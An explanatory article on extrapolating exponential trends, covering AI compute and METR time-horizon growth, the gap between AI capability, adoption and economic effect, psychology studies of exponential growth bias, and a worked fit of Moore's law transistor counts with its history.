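# Extrapolating exponential trends in computing and AI capability, and telling slow visible impact from slow progress

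## What a growth trend is, and what it can be confused with

Trend extrapolation is a way of forecasting that fits a pattern to past data and extends it beyond their range. The best-known case in computing is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Researchers now plot similar trends for artificial intelligence (AI), including the computing power that companies use to build and run AI models and the models' results on tests. Many of these trends are exponential, and extending them by even a few years gives forecasts of very rapid change. Other observers look at payrolls and productivity statistics, find little change from a few years ago, and conclude that the technology has stalled. The two groups are often describing different quantities, and both have to reason about exponential growth, which people judge poorly by eye.

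Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, contrasts extrapolation with reasoning from first principles, for instance from the resources a human brain uses or the amount of training data that exists in a field. Extrapolation requires fewer assumptions about how the technology works, but for the same reason it gives little warning of when a pattern will break.

### Exponential growth and doubling time

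A quantity grows exponentially when it grows by a constant factor in each equal period. CEBM's *Exponential growth* (2020), an explainer by medical statisticians and doctors at Oxford, describes this in two equivalent ways. The speed of growth is proportional to the current size, so twenty breeding red kites will have twice as many chicks as ten. The quantity also has a fixed doubling time, meaning that it always takes equally long to double. Exponential growth need not be fast, although people often use "exponential" to mean that it is. Its speed increases as the quantity grows, and in the early stages the quantity may increase very little.

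If the quantity starts at N₀ and its doubling time is T, its size after a time t is

N(t) = N₀ × 2^(t/T)

and taking logarithms to base 2 gives

log₂ N(t) = log₂ N₀ + t/T

The right-hand side is a straight line with slope 1/T. Forecasters therefore plot such data on a logarithmic scale, where each equal step up the axis multiplies the value by the same factor (1, 10, 100, 1,000) and exponential growth appears as a straight line. A steeper line means a shorter doubling time, and a bend means the growth rate has changed.

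The Oxford explainer uses the start of the Covid-19 epidemic in the United Kingdom as an example. The running total of confirmed cases, nearly all of them in hospital, rose from 11 on 23 February 2020 to 12,647 on 23 March. On an ordinary chart, the total curves sharply upwards. Its natural logarithm follows a nearly straight line that rises by 0.251 a day. The natural logarithm of 2 is 0.693, so the total doubled every 0.693 / 0.251 days, or about every 2.8 days.

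For slower trends it helps to convert between doubling times and yearly growth. With T in months, the yearly factor is 2^(12/T).

| Doubling time | Growth factor per year | Growth factor over five years |
|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 1.4 | about 6 |
| 9 months | 2.5 | about 100 |
| 7 months | 3.3 | about 380 |
| 3.6 months | about 10 | about 100,000 |

Moore's law in its usual form belongs in the top row. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the AI computing capacity the world adds each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024. The record for the largest single AI data centre has grown faster, doubling every seven months since August 2024 by Epoch AI's count. A forecaster who uses the wrong one of these two doubling times will be off by a factor of almost four after five years.

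A yearly growth factor g converts to a doubling time in months with the formula T = 12 × log 2 / log g. Epoch AI estimates that quarterly additions grew roughly sixfold in 2023 and have grown 2.5-fold a year since, so the doubling time lengthened from under five months to about nine. The amount added each year can still rise when the growth rate falls this way. For example, something that grows from 1 to 6 in one year and from 6 to 15 in the next adds 5 and then 9. On a logarithmic chart, the line becomes visibly flatter, which a reader could mistake for the start of a stall.

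Counting backwards from the end, each doubling time halves the value, so seven doublings earlier the quantity is 1/128 of its final size, or 0.8%. With a doubling time of seven months, that point is about four years before the end. With Moore's law, it is fourteen years before. The British Covid-19 case count followed a similar pattern. On 2 March 2020 it was 109, less than 1% of the count three weeks later. A politician at the end of February would have seen tens of new cases a day in a country with more than 100,000 hospital beds, and might reasonably have thought there were months to prepare. Psychologists call the tendency to underestimate such growth "exponential growth bias".

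### Inputs, capability, adoption and effect

A claim that AI progress is fast, or that it has stopped, may refer to any of four quantities. They influence one another, but they change at different rates, and people measure them in different ways.

Inputs are the chips, money and compute that developers put into models. Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run a model. Inputs are the easiest of the four to count. For example, the largest data centre in Epoch AI's records had the equivalent of 80,000 H100s (a widely used Nvidia AI chip) in August 2024, and the largest in June 2025 had the equivalent of 300,000. Better algorithms are also inputs, since they let developers get more out of the same chips. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), cites an estimate that algorithmic improvements make models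 three times more efficient each year.

Capability is what a model can do when tested. One widely cited measure is the 50% time horizon from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. It is the length of task that a model is predicted to complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR (2026) estimates that this horizon doubles every 196.5 days, or grows about 3.6-fold a year.

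Adoption is how widely and how intensively people use the technology, and measurements of it depend heavily on the survey question. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok 2026) follows a US Census Bureau survey in which 3.7% of firms said in September 2023 that they had used AI in the previous two weeks to produce goods or services. By late 2025, about 10% said so. If we fit an exponential to those two readings, the doubling time is about a year and a half, much longer than METR's figure for capability. Growth cannot stay exponential for long, because a share of firms cannot exceed 100%. In November 2025 the Bureau began asking about AI use in any business function, and measured adoption jumped to about 18% with no comparable change in what firms were doing.

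*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia, found a far higher number, with 69% of firms actively using AI. But that use can be shallow. More than two thirds of the executives used AI regularly themselves, yet average use was only 1.5 hours a week. Counts of users have the same weakness. *OpenAI's ChatGPT about to reach 1B weekly users as AI rivalry* (Hess, 2026) reported in July 2026 that ChatGPT was close to a billion weekly users, a mark OpenAI had meant to reach by the end of 2025. That count includes people who ask it one question a week and people who work with it all day, and it weights them equally.

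Effect is what changes in the economy or society as a result, and so far the changes are small. Nine in ten executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues reported no impact on employment or productivity at their own firms over the previous three years. In the Census survey, 95.7% of answers in the winter of 2025–26 reported no change in employment from AI, up slightly from 94.6% two years before, although adoption had risen. Carollo and colleagues also judge the effects on jobs and aggregate productivity to be small so far, and think the recent pickup in American productivity mostly has older causes.

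The St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) reports that productivity in the information sector has grown much faster since generative AI arrived than it usually does, and much faster than in the economy as a whole. It is also the only sector where fewer than 92% of firms told the Census Bureau that AI had left employment unchanged. The timing is consistent with an effect of AI but doesn't prove one. The contrast with the whole economy suggests that a national average is a poor place to look for early effects.

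Other writers divide the path into different stages. Narayanan's slides *AI as Normal Technology*, based on joint work with Sayash Kapoor, start with capability and put a separate product stage between capability and adoption. He pairs each stage with its own kind of evidence: benchmarks for methods, uplift studies (which measure how much a tool helps the people using it) for products, surveys for early adoption, and economic indicators for the adaptation of whole organisations. A productivity statistic is evidence about the last stage, so it reflects the state of the underlying methods only indirectly, through products, early adoption and organisational adaptation.

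### Two mistaken inferences

Small visible effects are weak evidence that capability has stalled, though people often infer a stall from them. They would be strong evidence only if rapid progress would have produced large effects by now, which depends on how long firms take to build products, learn to use them and reorganise their work. If those steps take years, this year's statistics may look the same whether the technology has stalled or is improving fast. But if a capability measure rose for a decade with no effect anywhere, there would be good reason to doubt that it measured anything useful.

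People readily mistake changes in adoption for changes in the technology, as they did in 2025. That September, the investment firm Apollo published a chart of the Census figures in which AI use at firms with 250 or more employees seemed to fall from around 14% to 12% over the summer. The programmer Simon Willison later updated the chart in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (2026). The share of these firms reporting AI use rose from about 30% in February 2026 to about 40% in October. The newer figures answer the Bureau's broader question, so they can't be joined to the old ones, but the rise between February and October doesn't depend on that comparison. The dip turned out to be a poor guide to adoption, and it said even less about what the models could do.

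The opposite mistake is to infer large effects from rapid growth in capability. Narayanan's slides give the example of Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would obviously do better within five years. Labour-market forecasters nonetheless expect the profession to grow for decades, and Narayanan adds that this does not seem to be because radiologists outperform AI at any identified capability. If he is right, even an accurate forecast of AI's capabilities in radiology could have led to a wrong prediction about jobs.

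People can make the same leap from a large adoption figure. Narayanan notes that 40% of American adults use generative AI, but it assists only an estimated 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours. From this he calculates that it raises labour productivity by only 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, which assumes that each assisted hour becomes 25% more productive. That assumption is generous for many tasks.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI's impacts will be gradual even if capabilities continue to advance rapidly, so a person can accept every capability trend in this field and still agree with them about the economy. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they find it strange that interest in their work surged after the launch of GPT-5, an OpenAI model that disappointed many users, because their argument does not depend on whether a new model is disappointing or impressive.

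### Schrittwieser's comparison with Covid-19

In his essay *Failing to Understand the Exponential, Again* (27 September 2025), Julian Schrittwieser argued that people mistake rapid AI progress for a stall. Schrittwieser is a researcher at the AI company Anthropic and earlier worked on the game-playing systems AlphaGo and AlphaZero at DeepMind. He compared talk of an AI bubble with the first weeks of Covid-19. By then, he argued, anyone who extended the trend could see the scale and timing of the pandemic, yet politicians and commentators "kept treating it as a remote possibility or a localized phenomenon" (quoted in PPC Land). He argued that people make the same error with AI when they chat with two successive models, notice little difference and decide that progress has ended.

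Schrittwieser based his argument on METR's time horizon and GDPval. The time horizon had been doubling about every seven months and had passed two hours with the newest models. GDPval is an OpenAI evaluation of 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, in which professionals compared work by models and by human experts without knowing which was which. The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, came close to matching the experts. Schrittwieser extrapolated these trends and forecast that models would work autonomously for a full eight-hour day by the middle of 2026, and that at least one would match human experts across many industries before the end of that year. He also forecast that models would frequently outperform experts on many tasks by the end of 2027.

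The eight-hour forecast follows from the arithmetic above. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives GPT-5, which it added in August 2025, a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Reaching eight hours takes 1.8 more doublings, which at seven months each leads to late August 2026. METR's first set of tasks gave a shorter doubling time of 165 days for models released since 2023, and at that pace the date is the beginning of June. The trend alone implies "mid-2026", although Schrittwieser's employer sells such models and has an interest in the conclusion.

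Critics reply that the trend lines don't justify such forecasts. The forum post *Reactions to METR task length paper are insane* objects that METR's plot has too few points, and the older *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth* argues that every exponential eventually reaches a limit.

The comparison with Covid-19 works well as a point about perception. In both cases people look at the present level, or at the change since last month, when the forecast depends on the growth rate. The comparison is weaker as an argument that the AI trend will continue. Epidemiologists understand that an epidemic grows exponentially because each infected person infects others, whereas the steady growth of the time horizon is a regularity that METR found in test results. Even the epidemic did not stay on its exponential trend. Four more doublings after 23 March would have meant more Covid-19 admissions than the National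 Health Service had beds, but the country took action and prevented this.

The two series also measure different things. The British figures counted people ill enough to be in hospital, so anyone extending that line was forecasting the harm itself. A time horizon of eight hours is a result on a set of mostly software tasks. METR warns on the same page that such a result would not mean AI can automate all jobs, since most jobs involve working with other people and have goals that no program can score. Schrittwieser's line therefore supports a forecast about capability, but forecasting employment or output also requires evidence of how quickly organisations put that capability to use.

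## Checking your own sense of exponential growth

Psychologists have measured exponential growth bias since the 1970s, usually by showing people the start of a series and asking them to continue it. Their results can help you judge how far to distrust an intuitive guess. In some experiments, people also guessed more accurately when the growth was presented differently.

### How far guesses fall short

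Wagenaar and Sagaria published the best-known of these experiments in 1975. They asked people to extrapolate exponentially growing series by intuition, some in the form of numbers and some in the form of graphs, and fitted a simple model to the answers. Timmers and Wagenaar (1977), in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, describe that model and use it again. If a series grows as e^(bx), with x in years, the true multiplier for each year is e^b. People extrapolated as if the multiplier were

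α × e^(βb)

Here β is the share of the exponent that a person takes into account, and α is a constant that doesn't depend on the growth rate. Someone with perfect intuition has α = 1 and β = 1. For most participants β was about 0.20 when they saw numbers and about 0.04 when they saw graphs. The better participants differed mainly in having a larger α. Timmers and Wagenaar think these people picked their answers from a range of larger numbers, more or less regardless of the growth they were shown.

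Jones proposed a rival account in 1977, in which people fit a simple polynomial to the data. In the extreme case, the polynomial is a straight line, which adds the same amount every year.

Timmers and Wagenaar's illustrative index shows how far each account falls short. Its yearly values from 1971 to 1975 are 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148. These are rounded powers of e, so b is 1 and the index grows about 2.7-fold a year. It reaches 22,026 by 1980.

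| How a person extends the series | Prediction for 1980 | Too small by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| True exponential | 22,026 | 1 |
| Parabola through the last three values | about 1,480 | 15 |
| Straight line through the last two values | about 610 | 36 |
| One fifth of the exponent (β = 0.20, α = 1) | about 400 | 55 |
| One twenty-fifth of the exponent (β = 0.04, α = 1) | about 180 | 120 |

The straight line adds 93 a year, because the index rose by 93 between 1974 and 1975. A person who uses a fifth of the exponent predicts growth of 22% a year, when the index grows by 172%. If we raise α slightly, to 1.1, that person's prediction becomes 650, which is close to the straight line. It is therefore hard to distinguish the two accounts using a rising series of this kind.

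Timmers and Wagenaar separated them by reversing the series. The numbers 22,026, 8,103, 2,981, 1,097 and 403 shrink at the same rate as the first index grew, and the best prediction for 1980 is 3. Someone who extends the last drop in a straight line falls below zero within a year, while someone who uses too little of the exponent gives a number that is too high. (A parabola through the last three values turns upwards and gives about 900 for 1976, but few people would give that answer.) They showed 35 students in Utrecht 21 falling series, allowed 30 seconds for each and told them not to use formal mathematics. One group had to predict the value for 1980.

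Their answers were too high, as the partial-exponent account predicts, but by much less than the earlier answers for rising series were too low. The median β was between 0.54 and 0.65, and about a quarter of the students got the decline right. For the falling index above, the median student's values of α and β give a prediction of about 10, roughly four times the correct value. The error for the rising index was 55-fold.

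This is evidence against straight-line extrapolation as a general explanation. Timmers and Wagenaar suggest a compromise in which people estimate a growth rate, but from the differences between successive numbers. A falling series starts with its largest differences, so its rate is easier to notice.

In one later study, though, participants' estimates did rise almost linearly on average. Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020), in *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, asked participants for the total number of coronavirus cases on each of the previous five days, 17 to 21 March. The estimates were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and they understated the growth over the period by 45.7%. Participants were recalling the recent past, so doubts about the future can't explain their error.

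A longer record doesn't seem to help either, which is the main finding of *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points*. The paper attributes the error to people applying a constant growth factor that is too small. Wagenaar and Timmers tried a more visual approach in 1979 with the pond-and-duckweed problem, in which a plant spreads over a pond. In *Is my visualization better than yours?*, Melnik-Leroy, Aidokas and colleagues (2023) list that study among the attempts that did not reduce the bias.

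### A dispute over the founding study

Hamann (2022), in *On getting it right by being wrong*, argues that a seminal and increasingly cited study of how laypeople extrapolate exponential growth is "seriously flawed". His summary doesn't name the study, but the description best fits Wagenaar and Sagaria's paper, which came near the start of the roughly fifty years of research he refers to and which later authors routinely cite. This raises the question of which findings would stand without it.

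The specific values of β for rising series would not, since they come from that paper. The contrast between rising and falling series would also be weaker, because in the experiment with the 35 students, Timmers and Wagenaar tested only falling series and compared the results with those of 1975.

Their second experiment doesn't have this problem. They showed 27 students 72 graphs, each with one curve heading for the top edge and one for the bottom, and asked which would arrive first. The two curves would always have arrived at the same moment, but one was accelerating and the other was slowing down. The students chose the slowing curve 67% of the time. The researchers had flipped half the graphs upside down, so a preference for falling lines can't explain the result. The effect was large for the steepest curves and absent for the flattest.

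Plenty of other research supports the basic finding that people underestimate exponential growth. Lammers and colleagues found it with their own data. *Boosting the Understanding and Approval of Anti‐Corona Measures* (Jäckle and Ettensperger, 2021) repeated an American experiment from March 2020 with German students in November 2020, when the pandemic might already have taught people something, and found a similarly strong bias. Other experiments have found it in questions about money. People do guess too low, whatever is wrong with the founding study, but "one fifth of the exponent" shouldn't be treated as a constant of human psychology.

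### Overconfidence

People who make this error tend not to notice it. Cordes, Foltice and Langer (2019), in *Misperception of Exponential Growth*, gave 14 questions about household finance to 76 business students at a German university, all of whom had studied compound interest the year before. The students earned more for accurate answers. After each question, they estimated the chance that their answer was within 10% of the correct one. Their average estimate was 37%, but only 8% of the answers were that close. For questions about future values, the median answer was 54% too low.

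The students then answered the same questions with a pocket calculator, and the share of good answers rose to 75%. Almost all of the improvement came on questions for which they knew the formula, because a calculator prevents arithmetic errors but doesn't stop people from calculating the wrong thing. On the hardest questions, such as the final value of a savings plan with a deposit every year, only 10% of answers were within the margin even with the calculator, though the students thought 59% were.

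Levy and Tasoff (2017), in *Exponential-growth bias and overconfidence*, also found in a laboratory experiment that people overrate their ability to answer such questions, with or without a spreadsheet. They conclude that biased people ask for too little help. The students in the German experiment instead offered too much for help, an average of €8.52 for a calculator that raised their earnings by €7.04. For the hardest questions, they offered €8.65 for a gain of €1.62. Cordes and colleagues suspect the difference arose because they asked students to state their confidence, which made the students notice how unsure they were. If so, writing down a confidence level next to a first guess may help a forecaster, though the experiment did not test this separately.

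Knowing about the bias in general doesn't prevent it either. Schonger and Sele (2020), in *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, asked Swiss university students how they thought other participants had answered a question about exponential growth. More than 80% said the others had guessed too low, but most of these students had just guessed too low themselves.

### Remedies that researchers have tested

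Schonger and Sele designed their experiment mainly to compare growth rates with doubling times. In late March 2020 they gave 227 students from fields such as law, medicine and architecture a description of a country with 974 cases of an infectious disease. About half heard that cases were growing by 26% a day, and the others that they were doubling every three days, which is the same speed. A second question used slower growth, of 9% a day or one doubling every eight days. The third question was how many cases the country would avoid over 30 days by slowing from the fast rate to the slow one.

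| Question | True answer | Median guess from growth rate | Median guess from doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases after 30 days, slow spread | about 13,000 | 5,000 | 15,000 |
| Cases after 30 days, fast spread | about 1,000,000 | 15,000 | 256,000 |
| Cases avoided by slowing the spread | about 985,000 | 8,600 | 82,000 |

Students did better on all three questions when given a doubling time instead of a growth rate. For the fast spread, the share who guessed too low fell from 90% to 67%, and the median guess rose from about a sixty-seventh of the true value to about a quarter. In the 1975 model, with α set to 1, the median student used 39% of the exponent when given a growth rate and 80% when given a doubling time. For the slow spread, the median student given a growth rate used 63%. The share evidently depends on the question, and all three figures are well above 0.20.

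The improvement probably occurs because doublings are easy to count. Something that doubles every three days doubles ten times in thirty days, which multiplies it by 1,024. A person given a percentage first has to find the doubling time, which for modest rates is roughly 72 divided by the growth rate in percent. At 9% a day, that is 8 days.

The third question is the closest to a practical decision, and it produced the worst answers. Policymakers usually choose between two speeds of growth, and so do forecasters who disagree about a trend. Even with doubling times, the median student saw only a twelfth of the benefit of slowing the spread. Schonger and Sele suggest asking how much time a measure gains instead of how many cases it avoids, which can be worked out without a calculator. In their example, the country is ten doublings away from a million cases. That takes 30 days at the fast rate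 and 80 at the slow one, so slowing the spread gains 50 days.

Timmers and Wagenaar found something similar in 1977. They asked some of their students for the year in which a falling series would reach a given level. The correct answer was always 1980. Even the third-quartile answer, towards the late end of the range, was 1980 or 1982, depending on the size of the numbers. Asking "when" lets people answer on a scale they handle well, whereas "how much" requires them to name a number far outside the range they have seen.

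Turning a rising series into a falling one can itself help people judge exponential growth. Timmers and Wagenaar suggest replacing a price index with the amount of petrol a dollar buys, or a crime rate with the average time between crimes. For computing, the equivalent is tracking the cost of a fixed amount of calculation instead of the amount a dollar buys. The method works better with numbers than with graphs, because a falling exponential soon lies so close to the bottom of an ordinary chart that readers can't tell 148 from 3.

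Studies of logarithmic graphs have produced conflicting results. According to Melnik-Leroy and colleagues' summary of the research, Hutzler and colleagues (2021) found that people made more accurate estimates from epidemic curves on a logarithmic scale. They also found that changing the range of the vertical axis distorted people's predictions on a linear scale but not on a logarithmic one. Romano and colleagues (2020) found that a logarithmic scale made graphs harder to describe and to predict from.

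Melnik-Leroy and colleagues thought the explanation might be that reading a graph and extending it are different tasks. They showed 95 students in Vilnius invented Covid-19 figures for Spain, Finland and the Czech Republic, on either a linear or a logarithmic scale. When asked how many cases Spain had on a given day, 86% of students were right with the linear graph and 42% with the logarithmic one. On the logarithmic graph, the point lay halfway between the marks for 100 and 1,000, and many read it as 500 when it was about 300. But when asked whether Czech cases would grow like those in Spain or those in Finland, 96% chose correctly with the logarithmic graph and 60% with the linear one.

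Another question asked students for the number of Czech cases on day ten. They guessed too low from the linear graph and too high from the logarithmic one. A logarithmic scale is therefore good for seeing whether two things are growing at the same rate, but poor for estimating a future value by eye. AI researchers usually plot trends on logarithmic scales, so readers of their charts may be more likely to overestimate than the older experiments suggest.

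Short lessons also help. After two explanatory slides, computer science students raised their average estimate for day ten on the linear graph from 414 to 615, close to the correct answer of 640. Language students raised theirs from 282 to 406. Before the lesson, the two groups' answers had not differed significantly on any question, although the computer science students were more confident. Jäckle and Ettensperger also found that a simple educational intervention reduced the bias.

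### From given numbers to judgments about AI

Readers can use these methods to check their sense of AI trends, ideally by writing down a guess before calculating. For example, METR estimates that its 50% time horizon doubles every 196.5 days. If that pace holds, how many times longer will the horizon be after three years? Three years contain about 5.6 doublings, so the horizon would be nearly 48 times longer. Adding the first year's gain again each year gives about nine times. Dividing the logarithm of the guess by the logarithm of 48 gives the share of the correct exponent that the guess implies, which is about 60% for a guess of ten times.

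The condition "if that pace holds" matters. Timmers and Wagenaar began their questions with "If nothing will stop this decreasing trend", and the other forecasting experiments likewise scored answers on the assumption that growth would continue at the stated rate. That is a fair way to test arithmetic, but in a real forecast, whether the rate will hold is the main thing in dispute. Many processes that grow exponentially at first slow down later, so a person who guesses below the exponential may be allowing for that from experience. A low forecast for AI could come from exponential growth bias or from a considered view that the trend will bend. To tell which, one can ask the person separately whether the doubling time will stay constant and where the trend would lead if it did, since only a wrong answer to the second question is evidence of the bias.

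The experiments also spared participants from deciding which quantity to track, which anyone judging AI has to do. The researchers chose the quantity for the students in Utrecht and Zurich and stated its values. Most people who form a view of AI have only their own experience with a chatbot, some news reports and perhaps an impression of how many colleagues use it. The people in Schrittwieser's example, who chat with two successive models and notice little difference, haven't misjudged an exponential curve, because two impressions on tasks that both models can do contain no growth rate. They would need to decide what is doubling before a doubling time could help them.

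That choice can matter as much as the bias does. If the share of firms using AI doubled every year and a half, as in the Census Bureau's figures, it would be four times larger after three years, while the time horizon would be 48 times longer. Two people who each extrapolated one of these series correctly could therefore disagree by a factor of twelve about AI's growth over those three years.

The experiments explain why someone could look at an accurate chart of AI progress and still greatly underestimate the growth it implies. They provide no evidence that the trend will continue, because a psychologist can demonstrate the same bias with a made-up index. A person can calculate the growth correctly and still doubt the doubling time, and settling that doubt requires checking how the quantity was measured and how the line was fitted.

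## Fitting a trend: transistor counts as the worked example

A transistor is an electronic switch, and an integrated circuit, or chip, carries many of them on one piece of silicon, called a die. The data behind Moore's law cover more than half a century. Moore published two forecasts that we can now check, and researchers have tested the same kind of extrapolation on dozens of other technologies.

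### From counts to a doubling time

The first step is to choose a measure. "Transistors per chip" doesn't specify which chips to count. The series below follows processors for personal computers, starting with the Intel 4004, a calculator chip that was an ancestor of those processors.

| Year | Processor | Transistors | Logarithm to base 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | Intel 4004 | about 2,300 | 11.2 |
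| 1978 | Intel 8086 | 29,000 | 14.8 |
| 1985 | Intel 80386 | 275,000 | 18.1 |
| 1993 | Intel Pentium | 3.1 million | 21.6 |
| 2000 | Intel Pentium 4 | 42 million | 25.3 |
| 2006 | Intel Core 2 Duo | 291 million | 28.1 |
| 2012 | Intel Core i7 | 1.4 billion | 30.4 |
| 2022 | Apple M2 | 20 billion | 34.2 |

The last column rises by 23, one for each doubling. We then fit a straight line y = a + bt, where y is the logarithm, t is the number of years since 1971 and b is the number of doublings a year. The usual method, least squares, picks the line with the smallest sum of squared vertical distances to the points. Its slope is

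b = Σ(t − t̄)(y − ȳ) / Σ(t − t̄)²

where the bars mark averages. For these eight chips, b is 972 / 2,127, or 0.457 doublings a year. The doubling time is 1/b, about 2.2 years or 26 months.

The standard formula for the error of a slope gives a 95% range of about 25 to 28 months for the doubling time. That range is too narrow because the formula assumes that the true trend is a straight line with points scattered randomly around it. The first and last chips lie below the fitted line and those of 2000 and 2006 lie above it, as they would if growth were slowing. Counts doubled every 2.1 years from 1971 to 2006 and every 2.6 years from 2006 to 2022. Plotting the gaps between the points and the line is therefore worthwhile before quoting a doubling time.

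Reading the slope also takes some care. Mollick (2006), in a history of Moore's law, fitted a curve to the density of 43 memory chips from the late 1970s to the mid-1990s. He reports an improvement of 31% a year and a doubling about every 26 months, but at 31% a year, density takes 31 months to double. The two figures roughly agree if 0.31 is the slope in natural logarithms, which gives a doubling time of 0.693 / 0.31 years, or 27 months, and yearly growth of 36%.

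A quicker method uses only the first and last points. NVIDIA says its Rubin processor, an AI chip that entered full production in 2026, has 336 billion transistors. That is 146 million times as many as the 4004 had, or 27.1 doublings in 55 years, one every 2.03 years. But Rubin consists of two dies that work as one processor. Counting a single die, which has 168 billion transistors, gives 26.1 doublings, one every 2.11 years. The definition of a chip hardly affects the result over 55 years, but it could account for all of the growth over two years, since a company that joins two dies doubles its count without improving the silicon.

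Extending the line for personal computers to 2026 gives about 113 billion transistors, a third of Rubin's total. A series that runs from a calculator chip to the largest processor in a data centre reflects a change in the kind of product as well as progress in making transistors.

Errors in the counts matter less. A 2022 article from USC Viterbi, the University of Southern California's engineering school, puts the transistor count of the Intel 8080 (1974) at 4,500, while other lists put it at 6,000. The difference is 0.4 doublings, or about ten months of growth. An error of that size would seriously distort a trend fitted to three years of data but would barely affect one fitted to fifty.

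### Moore's forecasts of 1965 and 1975

Gordon Moore was head of research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor when he made his first forecast. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Moore (1965) considered how many components (transistors, resistors and so on) a chip should have to minimize the cost per component. Adding components spreads the cost of the silicon and its package over more of them. But a more complex circuit is more likely to contain a defect that ruins it, so beyond some point the cost per component rises again.

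In 1965, Moore estimated that the cost per component was lowest on chips with 50 components. He expected that number to reach about 1,000 by 1970, when each component would cost a tenth as much. The number had roughly doubled every year, and he saw no reason why that rate should change much for at least ten years. He forecast that it would reach 65,000 by 1975.

Moore drew his line through only five data points, from 1959 to 1964, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*. In The Chip Letter's *Moore on Moore*, he recalls that he was just trying to get across that the technology had a future.

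The forecast still came close. The Los Angeles Times' *Better, Cheaper Chips* counts nine doublings in the ten years instead of the ten Moore forecast, so growth was about 500-fold and his figure was too high by a factor of two. But this success depends on which chips are counted. The 6502, a popular microprocessor of 1975, had about 4,500 transistors, a fourteenth of the forecast. The chips close to the forecast were memories, whose identical cells designers can pack tightly.

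Mollick also points out that the chart Moore published in 1975 contains no chips from 1965 to 1968. Moore explained in 1979 that hardly any products of those years came close to the potential limit of complexity. They would have fallen below the line. Leaving them out is reasonable if the line marks the technical frontier, but later writers reprinted the chart as if it described chips in general.

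Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, divided the growth since 1959 into its sources. Sixteen yearly doublings multiply the count by about 65,000. Larger dies contributed a factor of 20 and finer lines a factor of 32, for a combined factor of 640. He attributed the remaining factor of about 100 to "device and circuit cleverness", meaning designs that left less of the surface unused.

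Moore expected dies to keep growing and lines to keep shrinking at the same rates. He expected cleverness to add another factor of four at most, because a new kind of memory, the charge-coupled device (CCD), already came close to the maximum practical density. Over sixteen years, larger dies had contributed 4.3 doublings, finer lines 5.0 and cleverness 6.6. Without cleverness, growth falls from one doubling a year to 0.58, or one every 1.7 years. Moore suggested that the rate might approach a doubling every two years by the end of the decade.

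Splitting a trend this way has an advantage over extending the total, because a limit often affects one source of growth long before it shows in the total. The method still depends on knowing the technology. CCD memories failed as a product because natural background radiation disturbed them. As a result, Mollick writes, the slowdown came almost immediately instead of over five years. Moore's new slope was right, but the early slowdown left chips with fewer components than he had forecast.

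Moore's paper bases the revision on the limit to cleverness, but later accounts often give a different reason. The Computer History Museum and Semiconductor Engineering's *Moore's Law* both mention processors, which were less dense than memories and made up more of the newer data. The popular version of the law, a doubling every 18 months, is harder to explain. None of the authors Mollick spoke to could trace that figure to its source.

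### A trend that the industry aimed for

Chip companies planned their products years ahead and came to use Moore's law as the schedule, though nothing in physics fixes the doubling time at two years. The Computer History Museum describes the law as a self-fulfilling prophecy that challenged engineers to deliver breakthroughs every year.

Mollick argues that competition kept chipmakers on schedule, especially after Japanese firms entered the memory chip market in the late 1970s. The Japanese government had paid 40% of the cost of a joint research programme, about a quarter of a billion dollars. For the next generation of memory chips, American companies tried new techniques that would also prepare them for the generation after it, and they ran late. Japanese firms improved an existing design, came to market almost two years earlier and took control of the market for that generation. Mollick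 writes that in earlier years such delays would have pushed back the whole generation and slowed the trend. Now a company that fell behind lost its market to one that kept pace, and trying to move faster risked the same loss.

This helps to explain why growth was so steady, but it also makes the trend depend on what the industry can and will spend. *The real cost of sequencing*, a paper that compares the falling cost of reading DNA with computing, cites Rock's law, which says that the cost of building a chip factory doubles about every four years. The paper also describes the long exponential in chips as a chain of separate innovations, each of which improved slowly at first, then quickly, then levelled off as another took over. A forecast that transistor counts will keep doubling therefore assumes that engineers will find the next innovation and that someone will pay for the factory.

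### When smaller transistors stopped bringing faster clocks

For several decades, smaller transistors were also faster. Moore noted in 1965 that shrinking a circuit lets it run faster at the same power per unit of area. In 1974, Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM worked out the rules, which engineers call Dennard scaling.

Suppose every dimension of a transistor shrinks by a factor of k, typically about 1.4 from one generation to the next. Each transistor then takes up 1/k² of the area, so about twice as many fit on the same die. The power a transistor uses when it switches is proportional to CV²f, where C is its capacitance (how much charge it stores per volt), V is the voltage and f is the clock speed in cycles per second. Capacitance falls by a factor of k. If designers also lower the voltage by a factor of k and raise the clock speed by the same factor, the power per transistor falls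 by a factor of k², the same factor as its area. The chip then has about twice as many transistors, running about 1.4 times faster, and produces no more heat.

| Change per generation | Dennard scaling | Voltage fixed, faster clock | Voltage and clock fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per unit of area | k² | k² | k² |
| Clock speed | k | k | 1 |
| Power per transistor | 1/k² | 1 | 1/k |
| Power per unit of area | 1 | k² | k |

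In the mid-2000s, designers could no longer lower the voltage at the same pace. The current a transistor leaks when off grows exponentially as the voltage at which it switches on falls. With the voltage fixed, raising the clock speed as before would have doubled the heat per unit of area each generation. Chip makers instead kept clock speeds roughly constant and used the additional transistors for more processor cores, more on-chip memory and specialised circuits.

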